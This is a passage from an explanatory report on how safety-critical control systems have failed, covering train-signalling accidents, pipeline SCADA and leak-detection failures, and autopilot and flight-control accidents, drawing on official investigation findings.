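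The NTSB gave two probable causes, the failure of the track-circuit electronics and WMATA's failure to ensure that staff systemwide used the improved test. The control loop's sensor failed, and the computer responded correctly to a false measurement. The manufacturer had known that its equipment could oscillate but considered the effect harmless because it had never been known to affect train detection. A 1980 safety analysis of possible collisions had not examined failures inside the track circuits. In late 2009, technicians tested 1,482 circuits and found the type of oscillation seen at Fort Totten in another 82, but it was strong enough to need correction under WMATA's standard in only eight.

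### Wenzhou and Balasore

On 23 July 2011, a high-speed train ran into the back of another on a viaduct near Wenzhou, China, during a thunderstorm. The crash killed 40 people and injured 172 (Yang and Cao, 2012). A signal had wrongly shown green because a fuse in a signalling unit had failed, according to Railway Gazette's summary of the official report. The failure also appears to have stopped the track circuit from detecting trains. Five days after the crash, the head of the regional railway bureau told an investigation meeting that lightning had struck the equipment and the signal had then failed to change from green to red (Beijing Review, 2011).

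People had some chance to intervene. A station technician noticed three malfunctioning signals but missed the one that was falsely green. The dispatcher was handling at least ten trains while lightning struck up to 50 times a minute. He let the first train continue cautiously and told its driver to proceed by sight below 20 km/h if he met a red light. The faulty signalling then stopped the train. Its driver tried to override the protection system and move on, but he could not reach the dispatcher by radio, and the track circuit was not detecting his train.

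At both Fort Totten and Wenzhou, a fault stopped a train and also hid it from the equipment that should have protected it from behind. At Fort Totten, a false signal held up a relay that would have dropped if the signal had disappeared. At Wenzhou, a signal stayed green after a fuse blew, although under the closed circuit principle a blown fuse should turn a signal red. The hardware failure started the sequence, but the design that let it produce a green light was the more serious fault. According to Yang and Cao, the official report blamed both flawed design and poor management.

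The Balasore collision began with faulty wiring. On 2 June 2023, the Coromandel Express approached Bahanaga Bazar station with a green signal to run straight through on the main line. India Infra Hub's *Human Error, Multiple Lapses Caused Balasore Train Tragedy*, which quotes the safety commissioner's report, says that the switches were set for a loop line. A goods train loaded with iron ore was standing on the loop. The express hit it at about 80 mph, according to Trains' *Error during signal repairs led to rail disaster in India, report says* (2023). A minister told the Rajya Sabha (2023), India's upper house, that the locomotive and 21 coaches derailed and that some of them struck the last two coaches of a third train passing on another line.

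Early reports gave a death toll of 288. In July the railway minister put it at 295, with another 176 people seriously injured (Vaishnaw, 2023, *Inquiry report on Balasore train accident*).

An interlocking is supposed to prevent a green signal for one track when the switches lead to another. But it gets its information about the switches through circuits, so a wire connected to the wrong place can produce a false signal even if the program is correct. The commissioner attributed the false signal to mistakes in altering the signalling circuits, some made earlier and some while workers were replacing an electric barrier at a level crossing. Angikar's *Odisha train tragedy* dates the earlier work to 2018 and the later work to a few hours before the accident. The workers did not have a circuit diagram, according to a Reuters report cited by Trains.

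India's railways also had a warning. The commissioner described a similar incident, also caused by faulty wiring, at another station in the same division in May 2022. He concluded that the Balasore accident would not have happened if the railway had dealt with incorrect wiring then, Sambad English reported.

### A programming error in Hong Kong

On 18 March 2019, two trains collided near Central station in Hong Kong during a test of a new signalling system. The city's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department traced the collision to a programming error that the contractor had introduced while correcting the system's software during development (EMSD, 2019).

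The system had three computers that could control the trains in the area: a primary, a secondary and a third on standby. The third received only part of the primary's data. If the primary and secondary both had trouble, control passed automatically to the third. Because of the programming error, the third computer took over without the data for a crossover, a short stretch of track that links two lines. Automatic train protection therefore could not stop two trains from entering the crossover at the same time.

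In this case, the logic and data inside the controller failed, not the rails or wiring. The third computer was meant to keep the railway running if the other two failed, but it also created a new way for trains to collide. EMSD called it a non-standard design and found that the contractor had not fully included its risks in the safety assessment. The contractor could also have run more simulations before testing with real trains. The department told the railway company, MTR, that it should have relied less on the contractor's judgement, particularly with an unusual design.

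### The missing speed limits on the Cambrian line

The Cambrian lines in Wales have no lineside signals. Instead, a control computer radios each train a movement authority, which is permission to travel along a certain stretch of track, and the speed limits that apply there. In October 2017, seven temporary speed limits were in force, all on the approach to level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming.

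Just after 11 p.m. on 19 October, a train requested part of a movement authority that it had already released and that was now assigned to another train. The control computer restarted itself, as it was designed to do in such conflicts. These restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year. Each one erased the temporary speed limits from the computer's memory, and a second computer was supposed to send them again, but this time it did not.

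Before letting trains run, signallers were supposed to check that the limits were back by comparing those on a screen with a printed list, then click a button to resume service. The screen showed every limit in place, with green flags, and the button was available, but the data on the screen was from before the restart. RAIB found that one part of the second computer's program both sent the limits to the control computer and updated the signallers' screen. When that part failed, the control computer didn't receive the limits and the screen didn't update to show that they were missing.

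The next morning, three trains passed over the line and their drivers reported nothing. The fourth went through a 30 km/h limit near a level crossing at about 80 km/h, and its driver then reported that his display seemed wrong. No accident resulted.

The signallers' check was essential to the safety design. Engineers rate safety functions from level 1 to level 4 by how rarely they may fail, and this system had to meet level 4, which allowed about one dangerous failure in a billion hours. The second computer met only level 2, so the designers added the human check to make up the difference. The check could do this only if the screen had an independent source of data. Nobody wrote that requirement down, so the specification allowed a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats both the computer and the check. Engineers in France prepared the software specification and colleagues in Spain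 developed the program, and RAIB thinks the Spanish team probably never knew that the two functions had to be separate.

The manufacturer had already avoided the same problem on a French high-speed line, though unintentionally. Its safety case for the Welsh system relied heavily on the French project, which was still under development. The French project later moved temporary speed limits into permanent memory so that track workers wouldn't have to confirm them after every restart, which also prevented restarts from erasing them. The company could have made the same change in Wales but considered it unnecessary because the signallers were checking the screen.

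RAIB could not establish for certain why the program failed. The probable cause was a corrupted database, but staff deleted the database while restoring the service, and the system overwrote its logs. Little of the original design documentation could be found, so the manufacturer's successor had to build a replica in a laboratory and work out how its own software functioned. The failure probably also produced an error message, but only on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked.

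### Software, hardware, wiring, data and maintenance

The five cases involve different parts of the control loop:

| Case | Main technical fault | Part of the loop that failed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Totten, 2009 | Defective electronics, missed by maintenance tests | Train detection | 9 |
| Wenzhou, 2011 | Blown fuse in badly designed equipment | Train detection and signal | 40 |
| Cambrian line, 2017 | Software design that lost data and hid the loss | Speed limits and signallers' display | 0 |
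| Hong Kong, 2019 | Programming error that left out track data | Controller | 0 |
| Balasore, 2023 | Wiring altered incorrectly during maintenance | Circuits between track equipment and signal | 295 |

All 344 deaths followed failures that began in hardware or wiring. The two failures that began in software killed no one, but this doesn't show that railway software is safer than railway hardware. A test exposed the Hong Kong error, and the outcome in Wales depended on whether anyone was using the level crossing when the train came through. Nor can we estimate from five prominent cases how often each type of fault occurs.

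Software also affected how much harm a hardware fault could do. At Fort Totten, the programs deleted trains from the display and did not use data on where trains had been a moment earlier. A better program could have used the same data to detect that a train had vanished, and the NTSB urged WMATA to build one that would raise the alarm immediately.

The key evidence from the Cambrian failure was gone within a day, which also fits MacKenzie's suspicion that software errors are under-reported because they leave no physical trace. Simon French, Britain's Chief Inspector of Rail Accidents, said in a statement published with RAIB's findings that digital systems seldom break down, and that their dangerous failures tend to come from how people design or implement them. If he is right, counting broken components will miss many dangerous failures.

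Three of the five failures followed work meant to repair or improve the equipment: a new part at Fort Totten, a new crossing barrier at Balasore and a software correction in Hong Kong. A long period of safe operation is therefore weak evidence that a train-control system is still safe after someone has changed it.

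## How have pipeline control systems failed?

Pipelines usually break because of corrosion, bad welds or excavation damage, and rarely because of a computer. But a control system can let pressure rise in an already weak pipe, and it can leave control room operators unaware that the pipe has broken. Both have happened in the United States, in four accidents between 1999 and 2018 that killed 12 people.

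### What a controller sees and commands

Olympic Pipe Line Company ran about 400 miles of fuel pipeline in Washington and Oregon from a single control centre. According to the NTSB's *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington* (2002), its SCADA computer polled the field equipment every 3 to 7 seconds and raised an alarm when a reading crossed a preset level. Controllers used the computer to start and stop pumps, open and close valves, and adjust the flow. Each workstation showed only one of more than 40 screens at a time, so a controller had to know which one to open.

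Most field stations could also protect their own equipment if they lost contact with the control room, so a pump could stop or a valve could close without a command. Either could raise the pressure elsewhere on the line.

Controllers have to infer a leak from falling pressure, unexpected flow or a mismatch between volumes, and all of these also occur when nothing is leaking.

### Leak detection by mass balance

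The most direct way to infer a leak is to compare what enters the pipe with what leaves it. The amount stored in the pipe also changes, because higher pressure packs in slightly more liquid and stretches the steel. The software therefore calculates:

missing volume = inflow − outflow − increase in stored volume

Some volume can seem to be missing even when a pipeline isn't leaking, because the meters have small errors and the software has to estimate the stored volume from pressure and temperature readings at scattered points. The company therefore sets a threshold above zero, and the software raises an alarm only when the missing volume exceeds it.

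Suppose a pipeline carries 12 million gallons a day. In 15 minutes, 125,000 gallons go in and 121,500 come out. The pressure has risen a little, and the software estimates that the pipe now holds 1,000 gallons more than before. That leaves 2,500 gallons missing, or 2 per cent of the flow. Washington State requires companies to be able to locate a leak of 8 per cent of maximum flow within 15 minutes, according to the NTSB. If the company sets its alarm at that level, the threshold is 10,000 gallons, so the leak goes unnoticed. At this rate, the pipeline loses 240,000 gallons a day.

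Comparing volumes over a longer period can reveal smaller leaks, because random errors partly cancel out while the lost oil keeps adding up. The Canadian company Enbridge, for example, used separate alarms for periods of 5 minutes, 20 minutes and 2 hours, with the longest period used to detect the smallest leaks. But more oil escapes before a longer comparison is complete, and the extra time does not correct the error of a meter that always reads slightly high.

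Starting or stopping a pipeline upsets the calculation. A pressure change travels through oil at roughly a kilometre a second, so it takes two or three minutes to cover 100 miles. Until it arrives, the sensors at the two ends measure different conditions, and the estimate of stored volume can be badly wrong. A pipeline may also contain pockets of vapour where liquid has drained away from high ground, a condition called column separation. When the pumps restart, more oil goes in than comes out until these pockets are filled, and the pressure rises slowly, as also happens during a large leak.

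A company can avoid some false alarms by raising the alarm threshold or ignoring alarms during pipeline startup, but either choice makes a real leak easier to miss.

### Bellingham, 1999

On 10 June 1999, one of Olympic's pipelines burst in Bellingham, Washington, and released about 237,000 gallons of gasoline into a creek that ran through a park. The gasoline caught fire about an hour and a half later. Two ten-year-old boys died of their burns. An 18-year-old also died, most likely because he passed out from the fumes and drowned.

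The pipe had been weak for about five years. The NTSB concluded that a contractor's excavating machinery had gouged it during work on a water treatment plant in 1993 and 1994. Inspection tools sent through the pipe in 1996 and 1997 found irregularities that had not been there in 1991. Olympic planned to dig up that section but found the ground too wet, and an employee later decided the work was unnecessary.

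On the afternoon of the accident, a controller temporarily serving as system administrator added new records to a database on the computer running the pipeline. He had no formal training on the SCADA software. At about 3:10 p.m. the computer began to log errors. He checked his records, found nothing wrong and left the computer room for about 15 minutes without warning the controllers.

Another controller was switching the flow of gasoline from one delivery point to another. This normally raised the pressure behind the delivery point, and controllers usually responded by starting a second pump farther down the line. He sent the command to start that pump at 3:18:58, but the system did not execute it. He then telephoned an electrician at another station, who shut down a pump by hand. At about 3:25 the Bayview terminal shut down without a command from the control room, and the valve at its entrance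 began to close. The pressure just behind the valve rose from 215 to 1,494 pounds per square inch (psi) in about a minute. At 3:28 the damaged pipe burst more than 20 miles upstream.

Olympic had a backup computer, but it automatically copied the main computer's database, including the new records. The administrator tried to switch to the backup, but it never worked properly either. The controls recovered after a supervisor deleted the records. The NTSB concluded that the database work had probably caused the slowdown, although later tests could not reproduce it. Testing the changes on a separate computer first might have revealed the problem.

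Later modelling estimated that the surge peaked at 1,433 psi at the break, slightly below the section's legal operating limit of 1,456 psi. The NTSB thought that an undamaged pipe would probably have held, and that the controller could probably have prevented the surge if the computer had kept responding. On that view, the accident needed both the gouges and the computer failure. The Bayview valve had already closed unexpectedly 41 times in about six months because of high pressure, and each time the controllers had kept the surge too low to burst the pipe. Despite these warnings, Olympic never corrected the cause, and it had opened the Bayview terminal without testing all of its safety devices under realistic conditions.

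The control room also made the spill larger. Nobody there realised the pipe had burst, and the controller restarted the pumps at 4:16. Olympic estimated that a third of the gasoline escaped during the restart. The leak detection software issued an alert at 4:29, and 90 seconds later the controller started another pump. At about the same time, an Olympic employee who had smelled gasoline on his way home called the control room. Valves on both sides of the break were closed by 4:34.

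The NTSB later listed Bellingham among the accidents in which software detected a spill quickly, in 13 minutes. That figure is the time from the restart to the alert, which came an hour after the pipe burst. The software depended on SCADA data and needed at least 15 minutes of it to establish a baseline, so the computer failure had disabled leak detection as well.

Federal regulators responded with an advisory bulletin, RSPA's *Potential Service Interruptions in Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition Systems*. It advised companies to check that their SCADA computers had enough capacity for abnormal conditions and that modifications would not impair those computers.

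### The NTSB's 2005 study

Bellingham was one of 13 accidents on pipelines carrying oil and other hazardous liquids that the NTSB investigated between April 1992 and October 2004. In its 2005 study of SCADA, the NTSB found that some aspect of the control system had made ten of them more severe. The main problem was the delay between the first signs of a leak and the controller's response. The proportion among all pipeline accidents may be different, because the NTSB selects serious cases and began the study after noticing that controllers had missed leaks.

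During a 1996 pipeline accident near Gramercy, Louisiana, an alarm correctly indicated that more liquid was entering the line than leaving it, but the controller did not read it fully. It had appeared 11 seconds after one alarm and 4 seconds before another. He understood the problem when the same alarm appeared by itself an hour later. He told investigators that he always saw certain leak alarms when he adjusted that part of the line. The company had been receiving 150 to 200 leak alarms a day. After a review, it cut the number to 60, which is still an average of one every 24 minutes.

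The study ended with five recommendations to the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the federal regulator:

| Recommendation | Evidence behind it | What the regulator eventually did |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies follow an industry standard for SCADA screens | Cluttered displays, poor contrast and too many colours | Required it for new, expanded or replaced systems |
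| Make companies review their alarms | 26 of 78 control centres had no plan to do so | Required alarm management plans |
| Train controllers with simulated leaks | Only 23 of 91 control centres had simulators | Required training on a simulator or in a tabletop exercise |
| Collect data on controllers' fatigue in accident reports | The accident form did not ask about work schedules | Added questions about fatigue investigations to the form |
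| Require computer-based leak detection unless an engineering analysis finds it unnecessary | 12 of 28 pipelines with leaks above 50,000 gallons had none | Required an "effective system", which need not be computer-based |

The changes took years. In an interim reply in April 2006, PHMSA (2006) promised a public workshop and closer inspection of leak detection, but no new rules. It also encouraged all 421 hazardous-liquid pipeline operators to read the study, according to Safety+Health's *PHMSA warns operators about hazardous liquid leaks*. PHMSA issued the first three requirements in the table as part of a control-room rule in December 2009, but the rule's deadlines fell after the Marshall accident the following summer.

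The leak detection requirement took longer still. Pipelines built before October 2019 had until October 2024 to comply, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas. The rule requires companies to evaluate whether their systems can protect the public, property and the environment (reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 195.444*). It doesn't specify how small a leak a system must detect, so it leaves much more to the company's judgement than the Washington State rule.

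### Marshall, 2010

At 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, an Enbridge pipeline broke in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan. The cause was corrosion and cracks that had grown together under protective tape loosened from the steel, not a control system malfunction. After an inspection in 2005, Enbridge had left six crack-like defects unrepaired because it had calculated that they were safe.

The pipe broke while controllers in Edmonton, Alberta, were shutting the line down for a planned ten-hour stop. Three alarms appeared within seconds, and by 6:03 the mass-balance software had issued its alarm for the largest class of leak. All of these alarms were correct, but the analyst in charge of the software attributed the mass-balance alarm to column separation. That alarm cleared within minutes because the oil had stopped flowing.

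The line stood idle overnight. Residents began calling the emergency services about a smell at 9:25 p.m., but firefighters could not find the source and nobody told Enbridge. Control room staff restarted the line at 4:04 a.m. and pumped for about an hour, then tried again at 7:20 for about half an hour. The software issued more leak alarms, and staff noticed that far more oil was going in than coming out. They still blamed column separation, although the land around Marshall was fairly flat and the pressure did not rise as it should have in a filling pipe. Enbridge's own procedures allowed staff to keep pumping in such conditions for no more than ten minutes. A supervisor had just approved a third start when an employee of a gas company called at 11:17 a.m. to report oil on the ground. Enbridge began closing the valves by remote control within five minutes.

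About 843,000 gallons of oil spilled. According to the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), 81 per cent of it entered the pipe during the two restarts. Without them, the spill would have been about 160,000 gallons. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil. By 2012 the clean-up had cost more than $767 million.

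The NTSB blamed inadequate training for the staff's failure to recognise the rupture. Enbridge's software did detect it, so a more sensitive system might only have given staff more alarms to explain away. The designers had made the alarm depend on the flow of oil, so it stopped when the pumps did, even if the pipe had ruptured. An alarm that stayed on until somebody had ruled out a leak would have made it harder for the next shift to repeat the mistake.

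### San Bruno and the Merrimack Valley

Natural gas is more likely than crude oil to explode, and a controller may have much less time to prevent deaths. On 9 September 2010, a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) gas pipeline burst in San Bruno, California. The explosion and fire killed eight people and damaged or destroyed more than 100 homes, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Pipeline Safety* (2013).

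The NTSB traced the break to a section of pipe with a badly welded seam, which PG&E had installed in 1956 and never identified as defective. The pipe burst after the control system raised the pressure. That afternoon, workers were replacing a backup power supply at PG&E's terminal in Milpitas, where the pipeline began, about 40 miles upstream of the break. The work cut power to some of the pressure instruments, which then sent falsely low readings. In response, the controls opened the valves that regulated the gas, which raised the real pressure. Mechanical backup valves limited the increase, and the pressure at San Bruno had reached about 386 psi when the pipe burst. This was above the usual operating limit of 375 psi but below the legal maximum of 400, and a sound pipe should have withstood it, as at Bellingham.

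PG&E then took 95 minutes to stop the gas. The SCADA system showed pressure falling but did little to help staff locate the break, and workers had to travel to the valves and close them by hand. The NTSB recommended automatic or remotely controlled valves in populated areas, and tools for locating leaks.

Automated valves, however, can close accidentally and even cause a rupture, according to the GAO. The surge at Bellingham began when an automatic valve closed while gasoline was flowing through it. Since 2022, PHMSA has required valves that can isolate a rupture quickly on most new or fully replaced large pipelines, but the rule did not cover existing pipelines.

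On 13 September 2018, in the Merrimack Valley of Massachusetts, a crew working for Columbia Gas disconnected an old cast-iron gas main. The sensing lines that controlled how much gas the pressure regulators supplied were still attached to it. As pressure in the abandoned main fell, the regulators fed more and more gas into the live pipes. These pipes did not break, but they carried the excess gas into homes, and the resulting fires and explosions killed one person and damaged 131 buildings. The regulators were mechanical, but a computerised control loop with a false sensor reading fails in the same way.

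The company's monitoring centre in Ohio received high-pressure alarms at 4:04 and 4:05 p.m., several minutes before the first emergency call. The computer did not help cause the overpressure, but it was limited to monitoring, so the controller could not close any valves from Ohio and had to telephone technicians in Massachusetts, who shut off the faulty regulator station at about 4:30.

### What the incident data record

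Companies reported 1,497 incidents on American pipelines carrying oil, fuel and other liquids between 2021 and 2025. The trade associations' API and LEPA's *2025 Pipeline Performance Report* sorts them by cause, using PHMSA data from March 2026. It gives separate figures for the 334 incidents that affected people or the environment:

| Cause | All incidents | Affecting people or the environment | Volume spilled in the second group |
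|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure | 45% | 21% | 13% |
| Corrosion | 27% | 35% | 24% |
| Incorrect operation | 11% | 12% | 7% |
| Failure of pipe material or weld | 6% | 12% | 23% |
| Natural forces | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Excavation | 2% | 7% | 8% |
| Other outside force | 2% | 6% | 14% |
| Other | 2% | 4% | 8% |

Equipment failure leads the first column mainly because it causes many small leaks at pumps, valves and fittings. Corrosion and defective pipe matter more in accidents that harm people or the environment, where together they account for almost half of the volume spilled.

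The table has no row for control systems, and sorting accidents by main cause would hide much of their contribution. Bellingham belongs under excavation, Marshall under corrosion or pipe failure, and San Bruno under defective welding. The effect that the NTSB found most often was delay, and we would need data on delay to measure it. The GAO judged in 2013 that PHMSA's data on response times were too unreliable for this, because companies could leave some fields blank and interpreted others differently.

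The total number of pipeline incidents fell by 22 per cent, from 347 in 2021 to 270 in 2025, but the number affecting people or the environment rose from 61 to 68. The associations present the fall in the total as evidence that pipelines are getting safer. The number of incidents affecting people or the environment fluctuated from year to year, so its rise is weak evidence of deterioration, but it doesn't support a claim of improvement either.

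Older totals are not comparable with these because, as the National Academies note, the reporting threshold fell in 2002 from 50 barrels (2,100 gallons) to 5 gallons. About 81 per cent of the incidents from 2021 to 2025 released 50 barrels or less, and many of these would not have counted under the old threshold. In 2026 PHMSA proposed changing the definition of property damage that makes an incident reportable, which could create another break in the series.

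Deaths are too rare to show a trend. From 2007 to 2011, long-distance oil and gas pipelines killed about two people a year, according to the GAO, and San Bruno alone accounts for most of those deaths. Local gas distribution networks, like the one in the Merrimack Valley, caused most of the other pipeline deaths. The data are also of little use for assessing deliberate interference. The best-known cases are the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline and a 2008 explosion in Turkey whose cause is disputed.

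### How often control rooms find leaks first

The best-known figures on how often control rooms detect leaks come from Kiefner and Associates' *Leak Detection Study* (2012), commissioned by PHMSA, the US pipeline safety regulator. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary, *Study Finds Flaws in Pipeline Leak Detection Systems*, control rooms identified 17 per cent of leaks from hazardous-liquid pipelines, 16 per cent from long-distance gas pipelines and less than 1 per cent from local gas networks. PHMSA does not appear to have published a newer national figure as of 2026.

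In *API/AOPL Comments* (2012), two pipeline trade associations objected that a draft of the study reviewed past incidents only in outline, without working out whether leak detection could have reduced the harm in each one. This criticism is fair, because a low share of first detections can reflect the size and location of leaks more than the quality of the control room. In 2025, 56 per cent of reported liquid spills were no larger than five barrels (210 gallons), and software with the 10,000-gallon threshold in the earlier example would miss all of them. Most incidents also happen on company property, where a worker may see the leak.

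Large leaks are a better test, and the results are still poor. The NTSB looked at 28 leaks of more than 50,000 gallons from 2002 to 2004. Sixteen were on pipelines with leak detection systems, and the systems were first to detect six of those. Members of the public or other outsiders were first to find two of the 16, compared with five of the 12 leaks on pipelines without such systems. This suggests that the software helped, but the numbers are small, and the companies that installed it may have been better run in other ways.

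Small leaks can also do serious harm if they last long enough. In January 2025, Sunoco found jet fuel leaking from its Twin Oaks pipeline in Upper Makefield, Pennsylvania, where residents had complained for more than a year that their well water smelled of fuel. The leak was under a type A sleeve, a steel casing that strengthens a damaged pipe but does not seal it. In November 2025, PHMSA issued a safety advisory about these sleeves. Mass-balance systems are poorly suited to finding leaks this slow.

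## How have autopilots and automatic flight controls failed?

Five accidents between 2008 and 2019, which killed 583 people, show the main ways automatic flight controls fail. Each began with a false or missing measurement. In October 2025, an Airbus A320 pitched down without a command from its crew. No sensor appears to have been faulty, and investigators have not yet established the cause.

### Four systems called "the autopilot"

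Journalists often call all of an airliner's automation "the autopilot". Wise (2026), in *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall*, uses the word for all the automated systems in an Airbus's electronics bay. But at least four kinds of equipment go by that name, and they fail in different ways:

| System | What it does | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Moves the control surfaces to hold the altitude, heading or path that the crew has selected | Air France 447 |
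| Autothrottle | Sets engine power to hold a selected speed or thrust | Turkish Airlines 1951 |
| Flight-control computers | Turn control inputs, including the pilots' own, into movements of the control surfaces, and may limit them | Qantas 72 |
| Single-purpose functions | Make one kind of correction under particular conditions | Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302 |

Switching off the autopilot does not switch off the other three automatic flight controls. The single-purpose function that contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes worked only when the autopilot was off.

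All five accidents involved either a real stall or false readings that suggested one. A wing stalls, or loses much of its lift, when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. Even a level aircraft can stall if it is falling fast, because its wings then meet the air at a steep angle.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The airspeed readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot and autothrottle disconnected, as designed. The flight-control computers also switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall. The engines and control surfaces were working normally, and the airspeed readings recovered within about a minute.

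By then the co-pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The aircraft fell for about three and a half minutes and hit the ocean, killing all 228 people on board.

The stall was probably harder to recognise because the warning stopped when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, even though the aircraft was still stalled. The computers treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid below that speed because an airliner does not normally fly so slowly. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the airspeed reading rose and the warning came back. The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on each pilot's display, also disappeared and reappeared several times. The BEA thought the bars might have encouraged the pilot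 to keep the nose up.

The accident involved a gap in training as well as pilot error. The crew had a flyable aircraft and flew it into a stall. The BEA studied 13 earlier cases of lost airspeed on similar Airbuses, and those crews had kept control. It also found that the co-pilots had never practised hand-flying at high altitude or dealing with unreliable airspeed there. The autopilot normally did that flying, and it disconnected in the conditions they had not trained for.

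### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam with a faulty radio altimeter, an instrument that measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. The aircraft had two, and the left one showed minus 8 feet when the aircraft was almost 2,000 feet up, according to the Dutch Safety Board's 2010 report.

The autothrottle took its height readings from the left-hand altimeter. It was designed to close the throttles in the last seconds of a normal landing, and one condition for doing this was a height below 27 feet. The false reading met that condition, so the autothrottle cut the engines to idle. The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which worked, and it kept the aircraft on the descent path to the runway. As the speed fell, it had to keep raising the nose to stay on that path.

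The crew could have seen the falling airspeed, and their displays showed that the autothrottle was in its landing mode. But air traffic control had lined them up so close to the runway that they had to descend steeply to reach the normal path. Pilots expect the engines to idle in such a descent, so the fault produced nothing unusual at first. The crew were also late with their landing checklist and were still working through it as the aircraft slowed.

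The stall warning came at about 460 feet. The first officer began to push the throttles forward, but after the captain took over, the autothrottle, which was still on, moved them back to idle. By the time the crew applied full power, the aircraft was too low to recover. It crashed in a field short of the runway, and nine of the 135 people on board died.

The same altimeter fault had occurred on two of the aircraft's previous eight landings, and both times the crew had taken over the throttles and landed safely. Boeing and several airlines had known about erratic altimeters on this type of aircraft for years but had not considered them dangerous. The autothrottle could have detected the fault simply by comparing the two altimeters, since one showed almost 2,000 feet and the other showed the aircraft below ground.

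### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when it suddenly pitched down, and again less than three minutes later. People and objects hit the ceiling. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2011 report, 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The autopilot was already off. The captain pulled back on his control stick, but at first this had no effect because the flight-control computers were commanding the nose down.

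The false data came from one of three units that convert sensor signals into values such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. This unit sometimes sent one value under the label of another, so a number that described altitude could arrive as an angle of attack of about 50 degrees. The true angle was about 2 degrees. Most of these spikes were very short, and the flight-control computers had a filter that should have removed them:

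1. The computers received three readings of the angle of attack, one from each unit, and found the middle value.
2. If the readings from units 1 and 2 were both close to the middle value, the computers used the average of those two.
3. If either reading was too far from the middle value, the computers ignored the new data and kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
4. If the bad reading lasted for more than one second, the computers stopped using that unit for the rest of the flight.
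5. If it was shorter, the computers went back to the current average of units 1 and 2 at the end of the 1.2 seconds.

The filter could handle a single short spike or a reading that stayed wrong, but its designers had not considered two short spikes from the same unit 1.2 seconds apart. The first spike started the waiting period but ended too soon for the computers to reject the unit. The second arrived just as the waiting period ended, so it went into the average. Readings of 50 and 2 degrees average 26 degrees, which would mean a deep stall. Two protective functions responded, together commanding 10 degrees of nose-down movement from the elevator, the tail surface that controls pitch. The aircraft pitched down twice, losing 690 feet the first time and 400 feet the second.

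The A330 has three primary flight-control computers, but they all used the same filter, so the extra computers gave no protection against this flaw. Using the middle value of the three readings, as the computers did for most other measurements, would have kept the spike out. The Bureau knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours where the flaw made an aircraft pitch down. Any realistic amount of test flying would probably have missed the flaw. The Bureau could not determine why the unit began sending spikes.

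### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them higher and further forward. At high angles of attack the engines produce some lift of their own, which tends to push the nose up and makes the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail, to push the nose down. The original version worked as follows:

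1. MCAS read the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors. The other sensor took over on the next flight.
2. If the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were up and the angle was above a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second. At low speed it could continue for about nine seconds and move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees.
3. If a pilot pressed the electric trim switches, which also move the stabiliser, MCAS stopped.
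4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started again if the reading was still too high.

With a sensor stuck at a high reading, these steps repeated indefinitely. If the pilots did not move the stabiliser all the way back each time, the next activation would move it further from its original position.

An early design of MCAS was much less dangerous. According to the 2020 final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the system was originally meant for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It needed high readings for both acceleration and angle of attack, and it could move the stabiliser by only about 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser must move further to have the same effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the acceleration requirement, so a single angle-of-attack sensor could trigger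 the larger movement.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee found that a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the left angle-of-attack sensor, which read 21 degrees too high. Mechanics fitted the sensor the day before the crash, and on the aircraft's next flight it triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushes the nose down. The crew, who had a third pilot with them in the cockpit, eventually cut the power to the electric trim, which also disabled MCAS, and reached Jakarta safely. Their entry in the maintenance log did not mention the stall warning or the switches they had used. The next morning's captain countered MCAS more than 20 times without knowing that it existed, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. He then handed control to the first officer, who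 made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Boeing had by then told airlines how to respond. The crew cut power to the electric trim, but the aircraft was going so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser by hand. They appear to have restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators and the NTSB agreed that MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false sensor data. Ethiopia's final report attributed the sensor failure to electrical faults dating from the aircraft's manufacture, while the NTSB thought a bird had struck the sensor. The NTSB also objected that the report said too little about the crew, who had left the engines at take-off power.

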